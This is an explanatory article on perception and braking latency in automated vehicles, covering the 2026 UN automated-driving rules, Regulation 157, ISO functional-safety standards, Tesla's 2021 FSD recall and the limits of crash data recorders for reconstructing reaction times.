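A test of whether a car stops in time limits the total delay but doesn't measure it. Suppose a test requires cars to stop from 60 km/h within 35 m. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² can take up to 0.71 seconds to react, while a second car that brakes at 8 m/s² can take up to 1.06 seconds, so stronger braking can make up for about 350 ms of extra delay. If both cars took that long to react on a slippery road where they could brake at only 4 m/s², the second car would need almost 6 m more to stop.

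Fast perception is also easier to achieve on a test track, so a car that passes a test with one pedestrian may react later on a busy street.

### The new UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems that don't need constant supervision. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries voted separately because they belong to different agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognize one another's vehicle approvals. The 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, Canada and China, doesn't provide for mutual recognition.

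The rules were not yet in force in early December 2026. Under the 1958 agreement, the United Nations (2026) notified countries of draft Regulation No. 185 on July 30. The regulation takes effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the countries object. Under the 1998 agreement, each country has to start its own process for adopting all or part of the rules. A country that decides it can't adopt them has to explain why, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

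The new rules rely much less on fixed tests than Regulation 157 does. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must present a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the drafts as relying more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of vehicles in use than on pass/fail criteria.

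Such a comparison depends heavily on the reaction time assumed for the human driver. If a manufacturer assumes that a careful driver takes 1.0 second to react instead of 0.7, that driver travels 7.5 m further before braking at 25 m/s. An automated vehicle could then react later and still appear as safe as the driver. Regulation 157 narrows this choice by providing two driver models for deciding which collisions are preventable in three types of motorway event, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*. For the new rules, a proposed change described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the human benchmark, without presuming that any one approach is better.

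GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal that would exempt lane-keeping systems from the numerical limits in Regulation 157 if they are approved under the new regulation. Manufacturers would still need to show that these systems handle cut-ins safely, but could do so without the 0.35-second formula.

### Broken systems and slow ones

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which deals with hazards that arise when something in a vehicle malfunctions. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism responds. The vehicle has to detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval.

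Suppose a detector freezes just as the vehicle ahead starts to brake at 8 m/s². In the 60 km/h example above, the ego vehicle has 1.25 seconds before it must brake at 6 m/s². Suppose also that the backup software needs 0.15 seconds to take over and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond. If a monitor detects the missing results after 0.3 seconds, braking starts after 0.65 seconds, which is soon enough. If the monitor takes one second, the default delay at which Autoware's tracker reports an error, braking starts after 1.35 seconds and the vehicles collide.

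A detector that takes 150 ms instead of 100 ms in a crowded scene may be working as designed. In that case, the fault-tolerant time interval doesn't apply, because it starts only when a fault occurs. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough for the situation. Regulation 157 has a similar requirement that a "single perception malfunction without failure" should not lead to a hazardous event, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate how its design prevents this.

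For delay, such a demonstration would need latency measurements from the scenes that slow perception most.

### Tesla's 2021 recall

In October 2021, Tesla recalled certain cars running software version 2021.36.5.2, a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. Irregular neural-network processing could trigger false collision warnings or make the cars brake suddenly and dangerously. Justia's *Tesla Model Y 2021* gives the number of cars as 11,728.

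Tesla explained the cause in its NHTSA filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846*. When a chip woke from sleep, communication with it could fail, and the neural networks that processed video on it then ran less consistently than expected. When other vehicles were nearby, this could produce negative velocities for detected objects, which triggered the false warnings and braking. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* reports that the fault occurred in cars waking from Sentry Mode, which watches a parked car's surroundings, or from a standby mode for Tesla's Summon feature.

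The filing doesn't explain how irregular processing produced the wrong velocities. One possibility is the timestamp error described earlier, which can make a parked car appear to move. Another is that the software combined frames from different moments as if they had been captured at the same time.

In either case, the cars braked when they should not have, so the problem was not simply a slow response. A communication failure had made processing irregular, so a lower average latency would not necessarily have helped. Tesla fixed the fault with an over-the-air software update. The recall is good evidence that a timing fault can affect braking in cars on public roads, but it doesn't show how much steady delay a car can tolerate.

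### What crash records leave out

Manufacturers in the United States must report certain crashes involving automated driving systems and some driver-assistance systems. In 2026, NHTSA asked to renew these requirements in a simpler form, meant to reduce the reporting burden and focus on safety-critical information. But a crash report can include the vehicle's speed, the weather and the damage, and still have none of the times needed to calculate a reaction time.

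Regulation 157 requires a recorder that logs events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision or a severe system failure. It doesn't require an entry for the first detection of an object, a dropped frame or a late perception result. If slow perception caused a crash, the record might show only an emergency manoeuvre followed by a collision.

The timestamps are also too coarse for measuring latency, with a resolution of one second and an accuracy of plus or minus one second. Two events 100 ms apart can have timestamps a second apart if a new second begins between them, and two events 900 ms apart can have the same timestamp. When timestamps match, the recorder must show which event came first, but not by how much.

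Many cars also have an event data recorder, which stores measurements from around the time of a crash. The regulation for these recorders on EUR-Lex excludes the date and time of the event from the required data. To help investigators combine the event data with records from the automated-driving recorder, Regulation 157 requires access to the automated-driving recorder's entries for at least the 30 seconds before the event data recorder was triggered.

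The new UN rules could provide more evidence. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* explains that a triggering event, such as a collision, also starts a more detailed recording of how data change over time. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would require camera images from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026) lists another proposal, from the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, on recording detected objects and on data precision.

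Images and detected objects together could show whether the vehicle detected a pedestrian late or detected the pedestrian in time but braked late. The table uses round numbers for an imaginary crash to show why this difference matters.

| Time (s) | Event | Main reason for the wait since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The pedestrian is first visible to the camera | – |
| 0.2 | The first detection is available | Image capture, inference and message passing |
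| 0.5 | The tracker confirms the pedestrian | The tracker requires several detections |
| 1.3 | The software predicts a collision | The detector keeps changing the object's type, and the tracker discards its speed history each time |
| 1.8 | The software issues a brake command | Engineers added a pause to prevent false braking |
| 2.0 | The vehicle begins to slow down | Actuation lag |

The vehicle takes 2 seconds to react, but only the first 0.2 seconds is perception latency. Doubling the speed of the neural network would save less than 0.1 seconds. Keeping the object's speed history when its type changes could save up to 0.8 seconds. Removing the pause would save 0.5 seconds but might cause more false braking.

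To reconstruct such a timeline, an investigator would need the capture time of each camera frame, the time each detection became available, the history of each track (including changes of type), the predicted paths, the brake commands, the measured deceleration and a record of dropped frames. Synchronized clocks would have to time all of these. To tell whether inference or message passing delayed a detection, the investigator would also need the start and end times of each inference.

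The recording rate limits how precisely stored images can show when a pedestrian became visible. If the recorder keeps five images a second, the first image of the pedestrian may come almost 0.2 seconds after that moment, an uncertainty as large as the perception latency in the table.
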